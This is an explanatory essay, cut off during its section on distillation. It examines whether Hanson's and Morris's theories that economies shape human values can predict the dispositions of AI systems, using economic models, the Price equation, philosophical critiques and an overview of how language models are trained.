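# Do values follow the economy when the agents are engineered AI systems?

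## The claim that values follow the economy, and its extension to AI

Several scholars hold that moral values depend on how people make a living. On this view, foragers, farmers and industrial workers came to admire different things because different conduct succeeded in each economy, so morals changed when the economy did. An era-based forecast extends this pattern, using an account of the next economy to predict which values will succeed in it. If AI systems do most of the work in that economy, the forecast becomes a prediction about their values.

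Montesquieu, Voltaire and Adam Smith all had schemes of this sort. Robin Hanson, an American economist, and Ian Morris, a historian and archaeologist at Stanford University, have revived the approach since 2010 and used it to consider the future. They agree on the three eras but disagree about why modern people hold the values they do, and that disagreement matters a good deal when the approach is extended to machines.

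### Foragers, farmers and industrial people

Hanson developed his version of the claim on his blog, Overcoming Bias. In *Two Types of People*, he described two sorts of person and asked readers which they would rather be. The first sort works fewer hours at more complex jobs, spends more time on music, dance and stories, dislikes domination and material inequality, and wants everyone to have a say in group decisions. The second works longer at duller jobs, with more self-control and self-sacrifice, and feels more stress as a result. It also accepts authority more readily, including hereditary elites and slavery, and is less troubled by violence in war or against foreigners, children and animals. Hanson then explained that the first sort were foragers and the second farmers, though many readers will recognise a modern liberal and a traditional conservative.

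Hanson attributes the resemblance between modern and forager morals to wealth. People took on farmer ways when farming required it, under the pressure of fear, religion and conformity. When industry made them rich, the pressure eased and they drifted back to the forager ways that felt more natural. He allows one large exception, which is that people in rich countries still put up with ranking and orders at school and at work because industrial wealth depends on them. He therefore sees modern morals as mostly forager morals, at least outside working hours, and not as a separate set of industrial values.

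To test the idea in *Staying Like Foragers*, a 2026 restatement on Overcoming Bias, Hanson had three language models name 100 cultural changes in the West for each of four periods since 1400, and score each change as a move toward forager ways, toward farmer ways, or neither. Of the changes the models could classify, 89 per cent in the last century went toward forager ways, against 59 and 65 per cent in the two centuries before it and 37 per cent between 1400 and 1726. This fits his account, but it is weak evidence because the same models chose and scored the changes, in categories that Hanson supplied.

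In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, Morris (2015) describes an encounter in a Greek village in 1982. An old man rode past Morris's dig house on a donkey while his wife walked beside him under a heavy sack. When a student asked why she wasn't riding, the man answered that she didn't have a donkey. The students found the arrangement selfish, and he apparently found the question simple-minded. Morris explains the disagreement by energy capture, the way a society draws energy from the world around it. On this account, the old man held farming values, and the students held the values of people who burn coal, gas and oil.

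Foragers typically capture 5,000 to 10,000 kilocalories per person per day, farmers 10,000 to 30,000, and fossil-fuel users 50,000 to 200,000, according to Morris's *What do monkeys and humans have in common?* (2015). Foragers live in small groups that move around a lot, which makes it hard for anyone to maintain much inequality. Farmers stay put, produce more and need a complex division of labour, which in Morris's account only hierarchy could hold together. In fossil-fuel societies the division of labour became so complex that command from the top worked badly, and the societies that let people make their own decisions flourished. All three groups believe in fairness. For foragers and modern people it means treating everyone the same, but for farmers it meant treating different people differently, kings better than peasants and men better than women. Tolerance of violence instead falls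 at each step, from foragers, who accept a fair amount, to fossil-fuel users, who accept very little.

*Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, a scholarly review by Pitetti (2017), summarises Morris's explanation of how a society's way of getting energy shapes its moral values. Communities whose values suit their material situation are more likely to survive, so in time nearly all communities in that situation hold similar values. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ian Morris on what big-picture history teaches us*, Morris said that energy sets the advantages and disadvantages of the choices people make, but he does not claim that it dictates the result, and people choose without knowing which choice will succeed. Nobody could run the France of Louis XIV in the Kalahari Desert, for example, but the industrial age produced two rival systems, liberal democracy and the centralised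 rule of the Soviets and Nazis, and people had to find out which one worked better.

Morris and Hanson disagree about foragers' attitudes to violence. Morris ranks foragers as the most tolerant of it, while Hanson describes them as uneasy about war and expects a return to forager attitudes to reduce cruelty. They may disagree partly because Morris is thinking of people who settle their quarrels by force, and Hanson of war and harshness toward the weak. Even so, forecasters would reach different conclusions about what "forager values" imply for violence depending on which account they used.

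Morris and Hanson also disagree about the modern period. Reviewing Morris's book in Overcoming Bias' *Ian Morris on Foragers, Farmers, Industry, & Ems*, Hanson accepts that foraging and farming values were adaptations, because those eras lasted for hundreds or thousands of generations and poor groups repeatedly died out or lost their land. But industry has lasted fewer than a dozen generations, and most people are now too rich for poverty to weed out anyone's values. Surveys over time find the same people changing their views as they grow richer, which to Hanson looks like a built-in human response to wealth rather than selection. Morris rejects the idea that competition has slackened. In his 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, he agreed that countries and people now change course because they can see the disadvantages of the wrong values, even when no army forces them to. If Hanson is right,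 modern values depend on a built-in human response that an engineered system need not have.

Other critics doubt that energy is the right variable. Ranalli (2016), in *Fueling Value Change*, points out that Morris leaves out pastoralists, the herding peoples who prized toughness, loyalty and honour and made themselves ruling classes over farmers from Egypt to China. He also thinks that trading cities such as Athens and Venice came close to modern values because commerce gave individuals room for initiative, regardless of how much energy their ships brought in. He proposes looking instead at how a society organises its work. Hanson similarly complains that Morris assumes the central role of energy and never tests it against a rival. Ranalli's correction is useful for a forecast about AI because it shifts attention from the electricity a data centre consumes to the people who assign a system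 its tasks and decide whether to keep it.

Morris himself raises some of the exceptions. At Sungir, northeast of Moscow, foragers who lived some 32,000 years ago buried their dead, including children, in costumes with thousands of hand-drilled beads. If the graves dated from 2000 BC, archaeologists would have taken them for those of a chief's family. Morris told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that sites like this sat at choke points where mammoths had to pass, which gave a few foragers an unusually concentrated food supply. This explanation is plausible and keeps the link between livelihood and social order, but it also means that the label "forager" is only a loose guide to what any particular group was like.

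### What Hanson and Morris expect

Hanson's forecast has two stages. In *Forage vs Farm Future*, on Overcoming Bias, he reasons that if people keep getting richer, they will keep drifting toward forager attitudes for a while. He expects less war, more sexual freedom and more respect for the environment, along with continued acceptance of rank at school and work. At the extreme, people might wander virtual forests in bands while robots keep them safe and fed.

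The second stage depends on competition staying strong in the long run. If it does, both forager behaviour and farmer behaviour in its present form will suit our descendants' world badly, but Hanson thinks farmer behaviour is the better one to adapt. Through religion, honour, politeness and other means, farming pushed foragers, quickly by the standards of earlier change, into behaving in ways that felt quite unnatural. The same means might work again on people who face even stranger conditions. Hanson singles out stoicism, self-sacrifice and self-control, which he would separate from specific farmer values such as love of land or sexual monogamy. His main example is a low-income economy of brain emulations, which are computer models of particular human brains.

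This part of the forecast is more speculative than the first. Farmer culture once changed human habits through shame, honour and fear of the gods, but that is little evidence about minds that don't respond to them. Hanson's example makes this difficulty easy to miss, because an emulation would keep the human psychology they worked on.

By 2026 he had grown more pessimistic about the first stage as well. He thinks weak selection has let core values drift, largely regardless of whether they help a society survive. He thinks our civilisation will probably fall and be replaced by much less forager-like ones, perhaps built by descendants of today's Amish and Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews).

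Morris expects values to change but does not commit to a direction. He argues that if energy capture determines values, the ones we hold dearest will probably stop being helpful fairly soon, and people will abandon them for those of a fourth stage, after fossil fuels. According to Hanson's review, the book suggests that this stage could begin by 2082. Morris has described two possible outcomes. A solar-powered world of people linked brain to brain could be even more egalitarian than today's democracies, making inequality of any kind unthinkable. Or some people might merge with their technology faster than others and pull so far ahead that hierarchy would seem as natural as it did to the pharaohs.

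The same theory allows both outcomes. It implies that values will change if the economy does, but predicting how they will change requires already knowing which way of organising people, or machines, will win. Ranalli questions even the starting point, arguing that nuclear power or renewables could replace fossil fuels without a collapse or a leap into the posthuman, and that a society running on them might keep recognisably modern values.

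### The extension to AI

Neither writer lays out the extension to AI step by step. As an argument, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Economic conditions shaped human values through identifiable mechanisms, such as children learning from their elders, neighbours punishing misconduct, and some groups leaving more descendants than others.
2. Those mechanisms, or substitutes for them, act on AI systems.
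3. They push the values of AI systems in the same directions in which they pushed human values.
4. So the foraging, farming and industrial eras are a guide to the values of AI systems.

Everything Hanson and Morris say about the past bears on step 1. A reader can accept all of it and still reject step 2 by arguing that companies build AI systems deliberately and can rebuild the ones they dislike, whereas nobody designed the farming village. Step 2 may also hold for one mechanism and fail for another. For example, customers might drive some models off the market by not paying for them, even if models never punish one another for bad conduct.

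A reader can also accept step 2 and reject step 3, because economies shaped human values through human bodies and needs. Morris's account of why farming societies kept women at home is an example. He told 80,000 Hours that average live births per woman rose from a little over four among foragers to nearly seven under intensive farming, so most women spent their adult lives pregnant or minding small children. An AI system doesn't raise children or depend on a harvest, so the same competitive pressure might favour traits in it that no human era ever rewarded.

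Morris himself comes close to saying so. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that machine intelligence would model itself on human intelligence only if selective pressures pushed it that way. He added that humans have some say over those pressures, but that it would be foolish to think they have the only say. That amounts to a version of step 2 and leaves step 3 open. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, described a more concrete form of step 2, in which developers change a model, see whether it is useful, and run many more copies of it if it is. Wiblin called this artificial selection.

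If step 3 fails and step 2 holds, part of the forecast survives. History would still suggest that economically advantageous traits tend to spread, but it would not show which traits are advantageous for an AI system, and the contrast between foragers and farmers would no longer be relevant to the forecast.

### How a language model is made

Judging step 2 requires knowing roughly where an AI system's behaviour comes from. Most AI systems that now answer customers, draft documents or write software run on a large language model. The model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to predict text. Given a passage, the program computes the probability of each possible next word (or piece of a word), picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

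The first stage of building a model is pretraining. The developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model, most of it written by people. The model predicts each next word, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual word and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more probable. After a vast number of adjustments, the model can continue almost any kind of text, such as a sermon, a union leaflet or a sales pitch, but it does not yet have a consistent manner of its own. Human ideas about work, rank and fairness enter the weights at this stage. They come from every kind of society that left writing behind, and far more from recent societies than from old ones.

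In post-training, developers show the model examples of good answers and adjust its weights so that it produces similar ones. They also have it produce many answers to the same request, have people or other models rate them, and adjust the weights to make answers like the best ones more likely. For tasks with a checkable result, such as a program that must run correctly, an automatic test can replace the rater. Some developers work from a published specification of how the model should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec. These documents describe the developer's aims, but only tests of the model can show how closely it conforms to them.

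A company that uses the finished model can add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation or task begins. A bank might tell it to discuss only banking, and a games company might tell it to speak like a pirate. These instructions change the model's behaviour immediately but leave its weights unchanged, so the same weights can serve both companies at the same time.

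A farmer's child took in values over years from people who shared the same way of life and could punish lapses. A language model gets its tendencies from the writing of strangers and the developer's corrections, and its daily conduct then shifts with each customer's instructions. Economic pressure could enter at any of these points. Pressure that changed the weights would have a lasting effect, while the effect of pressure through a customer's instructions would end with the conversation.

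### Values and dispositions

The four steps refer to the "values" of AI systems, but the evidence usually doesn't support so strong a term. A value is a lasting preference that an agent acts on across many situations and, in the human case, usually endorses as right. The old man on the donkey had values in this sense, because he treated the arrangement as the natural order of things and did not need anyone to enforce it. A disposition is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way, whether or not the agent endorses the behaviour or has feelings about it.

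Suppose a shop's AI assistant gives way to every customer who complains. If it stops when the shop deletes one line from the system prompt, it was only following an instruction. If it gives way under many different prompts, in arguments about history as well as refunds, the model has a disposition to defer. Calling that disposition a value would require more evidence, such as the model still deferring when this interferes with another of its goals, and its stated reasons matching its conduct. Even then, it would be hard to establish that the model endorses deference, because a model trained on human writing can express conviction whether or not it has anything like conviction.

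Step 3 therefore has a weaker and a stronger reading. In the weaker reading, economic pressure gives AI systems dispositions that resemble those of farmers or foragers, such as deference to rank or a readiness to share, and an experimenter can look for these directly. In the stronger reading, the systems come to hold such things as values, as the old man did. Hanson and Morris make the stronger claim about humans.

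## How human values come to fit an economy

Step 1 of the argument holds that economic conditions shaped human values through identifiable mechanisms. At least four mechanisms could have done so, and an invented example helps distinguish them. In the example, workshops open in a district of day labourers, and many people take up skilled trades, which pay badly during a long apprenticeship and well afterwards. Forty years later, residents save more than their grandparents did, and more of them regard thrift as a virtue.

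### Four routes

A town's people may come to value thrift in several ways. Adults may start to value saving once they have money to put aside and something to save for. This is a direct response, in which a person's values shift with that person's own wealth or want. Or the adults may keep their old ways while their children grow up thriftier, because parents preached thrift or because the young copied neighbours who had done well. This is cultural transmission, or learning values from parents, elders and peers. Townspeople may also begin to shame spendthrifts and refuse to deal with them, which is norm enforcement. Finally, thrifty families may raise more surviving children, or thrifty towns may take over their neighbours' land, until the descendants of thrifty people outnumber everyone else. This is differential reproduction, which can change a population's values even if no individual's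 values change.

A researcher who followed the same people for decades would see a direct response as change within a single life, and cultural transmission as a gap between generations. If norm enforcement had restrained people's spending, they would begin to spend after moving somewhere their neighbours couldn't watch them. This test is imperfect because people who grow up under enforcement may feel shame even when unobserved and raise their children to feel it too. The researcher would have to count descendants to detect differential reproduction. Hanson bases his contrast between rich and poor attitudes on the World Values Survey, which questions new people in each round and so can't show whether individuals' views changed as they grew richer.

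Morris tells a story about a research trip to Kenya, which Pitetti retells in his review. Morris and a companion arrived determined not to be like colonial anthropologists, whose underpaid staff carried their belongings. They soon found they couldn't fend for themselves and hired local women to fetch water and cook. Morris thinks this shows a farming society pushing him into accepting hierarchy. Pitetti replies that Morris's values never changed, since his life in England already depended on the labour of people in poorer countries, and the trip only made that visible. The story doesn't settle the disagreement, because hiring the women shows that Morris put up with the arrangement, but not whether he came to think it right.

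The clearest examples of norm enforcement come from foragers. Morris reports that the Paliyan of South India and the Hadza of Tanzania bring ambitious men down by mocking their pretensions. Would-be chiefs tend to provoke an alliance of everyone they would have ruled, which Morris calls a coalition of losers. Equality in these bands therefore takes continual work and would probably not last long without it.

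Hanson suggested on Overcoming Bias that wealth loosened farmer morals because the social pressures that enforced them weighed more heavily on the poor. This is plausible, since a family that needs its neighbours' help to get through a bad winter can't risk their contempt, while a family with savings can ignore it. The account implies that a return to poverty would make people easier to discipline, and Hanson applies this to brain emulations, whose low incomes might make fear-based enforcement effective again.

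### How parents come to teach patience

Cultural transmission needs its own explanation, because parents could teach children almost anything. The economists Doepke and Zilibotti (2008), in *Occupational Choice and the Spirit of Capitalism*, propose that parents teach tastes that suit the life their children are likely to lead. They wanted to explain why Britain's industrialists came mostly from the middle classes, even though landowners had far more money to invest.

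In their model, people live for four periods, two as children and two as adults, and each adult has one child. Adults can't borrow or save, so in each period they consume what they earn. Each adult has a degree of patience, B, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the later half of adult life matters relative to the earlier half. An adult who consumes c₁ when young and c₂ when old gets a satisfaction from consumption of

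(1 − B) log c₁ + B log c₂.

Each occupation pays a wage w₁ to young adults and w₂ to older ones. In some jobs the two are equal. In others, mostly those that take years to learn, w₁ is low and w₂ is high.

Suppose a labourer earns 1 in both periods and a craftsman earns 0.5 and then 2. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the labourer's satisfaction is 0 whatever the value of B. The craftsman's is about −0.14 if B is 0.4, 0 if B is 0.5, and about 0.14 if B is 0.6. Impatient people therefore do better as labourers and patient people do better as craftsmen. Patience is also worth more to a craftsman, because each unit of B adds log(w₂/w₁) to a person's satisfaction, which is about 1.39 for the craftsman and 0 for the labourer.

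Parents in the model care about their children's satisfaction, though somewhat less than about their own, and they can raise a child's patience by spending effort on it. If a parent has patience B and spends effort l, the child's patience is

B′ = ψB̄ + (1 − ψ)B + f(l).

B̄ is the patience people have by nature, ψ is the rate at which acquired patience fades between generations, and f(l) is what the parent's effort adds. The middle term represents imitation, since children pick up some of their parents' attitudes without being taught. Parents have a reason to make the effort if they expect their child to enter a craft, but not if they expect the child to labour at a flat wage. A more patient child is then more likely to choose a craft, which gives the next generation of parents the same reason to teach patience.

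This feedback takes several generations to work. Suppose natural patience is 0.3, ψ is one half, and parents in each generation make an effort that adds 0.15. Starting from 0.3, the family's patience rises to 0.45, then 0.525, then about 0.56, and levels off at 0.6. If parents stopped the effort, the family's patience would sink back toward 0.3 just as gradually. Families that began with identical tastes can end up with very different ones, and in the full model, classes form around occupations.

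When people can borrow, the reward for patience no longer depends on their job. A craftsman who can borrow against his later wage can consume as much in youth as a labourer does, or more. Everyone then wants whichever job pays most over a lifetime, and craft families have no more reason than others to teach patience. The same set of jobs can thus go with different values, depending on whether people can borrow. Doepke and Zilibotti therefore expect classes to differ more in patience where financial markets are poor, and they mention student loans and credit cards as reasons the differences should be smaller now.

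In the model, landowners live largely on rents that don't rise with age or depend much on their own work, so they have no reason to teach their children patience and instead teach them to enjoy leisure, from classical music to fox hunting. This mattered little until industry offered large rewards to people willing to work hard and wait, which the middle classes were and the landowners weren't. But the industrialists' heirs could live on the family capital, so they took up the habits of the old elite. Doepke and Zilibotti call this the Buddenbrooks effect, after Thomas Mann's novel about the decline of a merchant family. It takes two or three generations, whereas economists who explain modern thrift by genetic selection point to pressures that have operated since farming began nearly 10,000 years ago.

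The model fits several findings that Doepke and Zilibotti cite. In American survey data, parents' saving habits help predict their children's choices about saving and schooling, even after controlling for many individual characteristics. The link is stronger for mothers than for fathers, which favors upbringing over genes as the explanation, since a child inherits about equally from both parents. In a field experiment with Danish households, highly educated adults discounted the future at rates about a third lower than less educated adults. This is weaker support, because patient people may simply stay in school longer. The model allows for that too, so the finding doesn't show whether parents respond to the jobs they foresee for their children. The later *Culture, Entrepreneurship, and Growth* (Doepke and Zilibotti, 2013) extends the reasoning to business founders, whose parents have an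 incentive to teach them to tolerate risk as well as to wait.

Alberto Bisin, an economist at New York University, and Thierry Verdier have modelled parents who want their children to behave as the parents themselves would wish, whereas parents in Doepke and Zilibotti's model judge the outcome from the child's point of view. The difference affects how closely values should track the economy. Parents who want children like themselves will pass on a religion or an ethnic identity whether or not it brings an economic advantage. Bisin (2017), in *The Evolution of Value Systems*, explains that the outcome in such models depends on where the population started, so two societies with the same economy can keep different values indefinitely. He thinks this describes the persistence of ethnic and religious traits fairly well.

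### When selection changes a population

Selection requires more than differential reproduction. In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for selection. Members of a population must differ (variation), offspring must resemble their parents in the traits that vary (heredity), and some variants must leave more offspring than others (differential reproduction). Genes can meet the heredity condition, but so can a value that children learn from their parents.

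Farming villages could easily have met the condition of differential reproduction, since some starved and others grew. Variation is harder to explain. Ranalli complains that Morris never says where new values come from, for example how anyone came to favour hierarchy in a band that mocked its upstarts. Ranalli's own answer is that people both want to dominate and resent being dominated, so values that favour hierarchy and values that oppose it appear in every era. If he is right, economies select from a fairly limited range of values that human nature keeps producing.

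George Price, an American who worked on evolutionary theory in London, published an equation in 1970 that shows how much of a change comes from selection and how much from imperfect inheritance:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

Here z is how much of the trait a parent has, w is how many descendants that parent leaves, and a bar marks the average over all parents. The left side is the change in the trait's average from one generation to the next. On the right, the selection part uses the covariance of w and z, which is positive if parents with more of the trait leave more descendants. The transmission part uses Δz, the difference in the trait between a parent and the average of that parent's descendants. E averages this difference over all parents, after multiplying it by each parent's number of descendants. The equation is bookkeeping that holds for any population, and it can't be used to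 predict anything until someone supplies the numbers.

Suppose half the people in a population are patient (z = 1) and half are not (z = 0). Patient people leave 1.2 descendants each and impatient people 1.0, so the average is 1.1. The covariance between patience and number of descendants is 0.05, and dividing it by 1.1 gives 0.045. If children always turn out like their parents, the patient share rises from 50 to 54.5 per cent in one generation.

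If a tenth of patient parents' children turn out impatient, the selection part stays the same. In the transmission part, Δz is −0.1 for the patient half, so the average of w Δz is 0.5 × 1.2 × (−0.1), or −0.06. Dividing by 1.1 gives −0.055. This outweighs the gain from selection, so the patient share falls from 50 to 49.1 per cent even though patient people still have more children than impatient people.

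In the same example, the long-run share of patient people depends on how many of their children become impatient. If a tenth do so in every generation, the patient share gradually falls to 40 per cent and stays there. If a sixth or more did, patience would eventually disappear, even though patient parents leave 20 per cent more descendants. If everyone left the same number of descendants but schools made a tenth of impatient parents' children patient, the share would rise from 50 to 55 per cent in one generation without any selection.

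Anyone using the equation also has to decide who counts as a descendant. When ten young men copy a successful merchant's habits, the resulting change belongs to the selection part if they count as his cultural descendants, and to the transmission part if only children count. Morris and Hanson's disagreement over whether competition still shapes values may come partly from this choice. Morris counts it as competition when a country changes course after seeing a rival do better, while Hanson looks for groups that die out or lose their land.

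Price's bookkeeping also works for groups. Suppose there are two villages of 100 people. The first has 80 people who share their food and 20 who hoard it, and the second has 20 sharers and 80 hoarders. Sharing helps the whole village, but hoarders do a little better than sharers in the same village. In the first village, sharers leave 1.4 descendants each and hoarders 1.5. In the second, sharers leave 1.0 and hoarders 1.1. The proportion of sharers falls in both villages, from 80 to 79 per cent in the first and from 20 to 18.5 per cent in the second. But their proportion of the combined population rises from 50 to almost 53 per cent, because the first village grows much faster.

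The gain is fragile, because hoarders go on spreading inside each village and would eventually win in both. Group selection can last only if something holds them back, which in human societies is often norm enforcement. Bisin argues more generally that group selection favours efficient arrangements only where groups can overcome free riding, which is extremely common. He adds that it is unclear what success means for a group. An individual's fitness is measured by descendants, but one society may overcome another through numbers, military strength or the resources it can spare for a fight. He cites a model by David Levine and Salvatore Modica in which spare resources decide conflicts. The winners are societies that limit their population, with property requirements for marriage and harsh penalties for births outside it. If success meant numbers, one would expect the opposite customs. The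 idea that groups end up with whatever works best therefore predicts very little unless we know how groups win.

### Which routes the forecasts need

Morris's forecast relies on competition at two levels. In Bisin's reconstruction, people choose a way of making a living that technology and climate allow. Competition between societies then selects the institutions that suit that livelihood, and individuals adopt the values that suit those institutions, in what Morris calls "billions of little cultural competitions".

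This needs all three of Lewontin's conditions to hold among societies, and competition strong enough to outweigh the values parents hand down for other reasons. A forecast also needs each economy to favour one set of values, which Bisin doubts. He examined Morris's comparison of countries, which sets the share of national income from outside agriculture against a survey scale running from traditional to secular values. The share explains only about a quarter of the variation in values between countries (R² = 0.24). Most of the relationship comes from a few countries with traditional values where farming still provides more than a fifth of income. Industrial countries are spread widely along the scale. On this evidence, leaving farming may help secular values take hold but doesn't guarantee them.

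Values could also shape the economy. Economists have found that the institutions colonisers imposed affected how prosperous their colonies later became. Morris nearly equates a society's institutions with the values that support them, so Bisin treats this finding as loose evidence against the claim that the economy comes first. He thinks values and institutions usually develop together. In England, respect for work and enterprise helped bring about more open institutions, which helped people with those values succeed. Northern Italy, where independent city-states were common in the Renaissance, still has more civic trust than the south, and Bisin thinks this explains part of its greater prosperity. If so, a forecaster who knows the next economy still needs to know the values that people bring to it.

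In Hanson's two-stage forecast, values change by a different route in each stage. The drift toward forager attitudes needs only wealth, a built-in liking for forager ways and weakening enforcement. His long-run prediction depends on competition among our descendants, so it needs people with some values to leave more descendants than people with others. It also needs tools of transmission and enforcement, such as religion and honour, that can make people live in ways that feel unnatural. Hanson has recently worried that values will drift regardless of whether they help a society survive. In Price's terms, he is describing a population where the transmission part of the change far outweighs the selection part.

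Doepke and Zilibotti's model gives a third kind of forecast. As in Hanson's account, wealth weakens the work ethic, but the change comes through parents, who foresee how their children will live and teach them accordingly. A family that grew rich but expected its grandchildren to be poor would go on teaching thrift. On Hanson's account, the same family would relax as soon as it was rich enough to ignore its neighbours. The two predictions could in principle be compared in families about to become richer or poorer.

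### Korsgaard and Seaford against Morris

Four other writers reply to Morris in his book, including the philosopher Christine Korsgaard and the classicist Richard Seaford. Both accept that ways of life affect values to some degree, but they think Morris misdescribes what a value is or what drives it.

Morris, as quoted by Pitetti, defines values as adaptive traits that people adjust to be as effective as possible. The man who rode past Morris's dig house on a donkey thought the arrangement was right, and would presumably have been offended to hear that he believed in it because it raised farm output. Korsgaard's reply, *Eternal Values, Evolving Values, and the Value of the Self*, separates the values a society happens to hold, which she calls positive values, from real moral values, the ones people ought to hold. She believes in moral progress toward real moral values, and wonders whether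 Morris thinks anything has real moral value.

Korsgaard (2010) made a related point before Morris gave his lectures. In *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality*, she argued that biologists who trace morality to the altruism of apes neglect what she calls normative self-government, the capacity to act because one thinks one ought to. People with this capacity can judge a profitable custom to be wrong and stop following it.

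Morris rejects her distinction. According to a review of his book posted on the discussion forum LessWrong, he sees only one real division, between the values that biology gave human beings and the forms these take in a particular society. Ranalli thinks Morris confuses the question of which society wins with the question of which one a person would want to live in. Rome lasted for centuries, but that did not help a Roman slave, and a sensible person might have preferred to live among the Essenes, an egalitarian Jewish sect that never became dominant.

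Korsgaard's objection rules out one version of step 1, in which people consciously pick their values for the results, but selection doesn't require that version. It requires only that people hold a value, act on it and pass it on, and conviction probably helps with all three. A farmer who deferred to his lord merely because it was useful would stop whenever he safely could. So people can sincerely believe a value is right even if competition explains why so many of them hold it. The objection also affects the stronger reading of step 3. If holding a value involves acting on the thought that one ought to, then an AI system shaped by economic pressure might defer as reliably as any farmer and still hold no value in Korsgaard's sense. No conclusion about which values AI systems should have follows from step 4.

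Seaford objects, in Pitetti's summary, that Morris treats competition and the pursuit of efficiency as the driving force of all cultural change, when they are the ruling ideas of modern capitalism. Morris's apparent law of history would then be a flattering picture of the present economic order. According to Bisin, Seaford also thinks that a theory that reduces values to adaptations can't explain how values help people overthrow the groups that dominate them.

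Morris dismissed the charge of ideology, comparing those who make it to Dorothy looking for a wizard behind the curtain in Oz. He said this wizard exists only in the imagination of modern academics. In his view, common sense, meaning the ability to learn from experience, shapes values. Pitetti points out that Morris later equates common sense with embracing markets and wage labour, which rather supports Seaford. A better reply would have been that farming societies competed, often violently, and that the losers' customs tended to disappear with them. Morris's account of the farming era contains plenty of material for this argument.

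That reply would save the claim that competition selects values, but not the claim that the selected values are efficient. Bisin, who does not object to economic explanations of culture, shows that selection among customs can settle on any of several stable outcomes, some of them wasteful. Slavery illustrates the difference. Morris calls forced labour functionally necessary to farming societies above a certain level of energy use. Ranalli answers that many farming societies did without slavery, and that it can't be understood in purely economic terms because it is fundamentally a relationship of power. If he is right, some of what Morris calls farming values served farm owners, and would have suited them even where farming did not need those values.

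Seaford's objection therefore applies to step 1, where Morris assumes that competition selects the values an economy needs, and to step 3, which infers the direction of the push from human history. The people who own and buy AI systems have their own interests, so what survives competition between the companies selling them may not be what the economy as a whole requires. The objection has less force against the claim that these companies compete, since they plainly do.

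## How an AI system gets its dispositions, and what developers can fix

Selection and cultural transmission both require offspring to resemble their parents. A farmer's son resembles his father through genes and upbringing, neither of which the father fully controls. A language model need not resemble its predecessor, because the developer chooses the text, ratings and principles that go into each training run. Models still resemble their predecessors somewhat, through channels that developers control to very different degrees.

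### Human text

In pretraining, a model learns to predict human writing and picks up the values expressed in it. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives the example of a model completing a sentence that begins "Killing innocent people is". The model will almost certainly choose a word of condemnation, because nearly everyone whose writing it learned from would have done the same. Heylighen argues that authors mostly express views their readers will accept, so a model trained on their texts gives ethical answers by default.

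What readers accept has changed a lot, though. Many authors in slave-holding societies took slavery for granted, and a model trained only on their work would presumably defend it. So the default Heylighen describes is the ethics of whoever wrote the training text.

Some evidence suggests that models carry the attitudes of a particular period. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans used a model trained on text from an earlier period to simulate political partisans, and could forecast the attitudes that partisans took in later crises. The model had evidently absorbed how each side thought, but the forecast is not evidence that it favoured either.

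Beliefs also tend to cluster. Americans who think humans are changing the climate tend to favour gun regulation, and those who oppose same-sex marriage tend to support military spending, although neither belief implies the other. In *The dynamics of cultural systems*, Jansson (2026) thinks language models succeed partly because they reproduce such patterns.

If Morris is right about energy and values, pretraining gives a model mostly the values of fossil-fuel societies. The farming values it learns come largely from landowners, priests and officials, because few peasants could write. Its training data includes no text from an economy in which AI systems do most of the work, so the values it gets from pretraining will lag behind such an economy until people or models have written about it.

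### Ratings and written principles

In post-training, developers try to choose among the tendencies supplied by pretraining. Heylighen compares this stage to the sense of taste. An animal that spits out a bitter berry avoids a likely poison, so taste selects against eating the berry before natural selection does so by killing the animals that swallow it. The psychologist Donald Campbell called such a substitute a vicarious selector. Ratings can substitute for the market in the same way, because a rater who marks down a rude answer makes rude answers less likely before any customer sees one and leaves. Similarly, the parents in Doepke and Zilibotti's model prepare a child for the job they expect the child to have.

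Raters, however, choose among answers rather than models, so a model's conduct can change a great deal without any model being chosen over another. In the Price equation, this change belongs to the transmission term, even though choosing among answers looks like selection.

A developer that knows how it wants its model to behave can also write that down. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a new constitution in January 2026. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Updated Constitution for Claude* (2026), earlier versions listed standalone rules, while this one explains the reasons behind each principle so that Claude can apply it in new situations. Claude does much of the work of turning the document into training data. It writes conversations in which the constitution might matter, answers that fit its principles, and rankings of possible answers, all of which Anthropic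 can use to train later versions (*Claude's new constitution*, 2026). Earlier models therefore help train later ones, but the standard comes from the written document rather than from the earlier models.

*Claude's Constitution*, the current text, is the final authority on what Anthropic wants Claude to be, and Anthropic aims to make its other guidance and training consistent with it. It covers only general-access models, because some models Anthropic builds for specialised uses don't fully fit it.

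OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, first released its Model Spec in 2024 and has revised it repeatedly since. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as a target for training and testing, usually set no more than three months ahead of what the company's models already do. Unlike Anthropic, which writes mainly for Claude, OpenAI writes mainly for human readers. The core of the Model Spec is a chain of command, which ranks instructions from OpenAI, businesses that build on its models, and users to settle which the model should follow when they conflict. Users and businesses can override many defaults, such as tone, but not hard rules, such as the ban on helping to make a bomb. The document also includes commitments about revenue and time spent on the site.

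OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products in the same market, but they aim for different things. OpenAI says that benefiting humanity is its own goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. Anthropic says it wants to shape Claude's values, and deliberately uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" for them. In the terms used here, OpenAI mostly wants a disposition to follow ranked instructions, while Anthropic hopes for something closer to a value. If the economy alone decided what developers train for, their aims would probably differ less.

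### Training on another model's output

Developers also train models on the output of other models, which is called distillation. A teacher model supplies answers or scores, and a student model learns to match them. This is meant to transfer skill, but the student can pick up other traits too.

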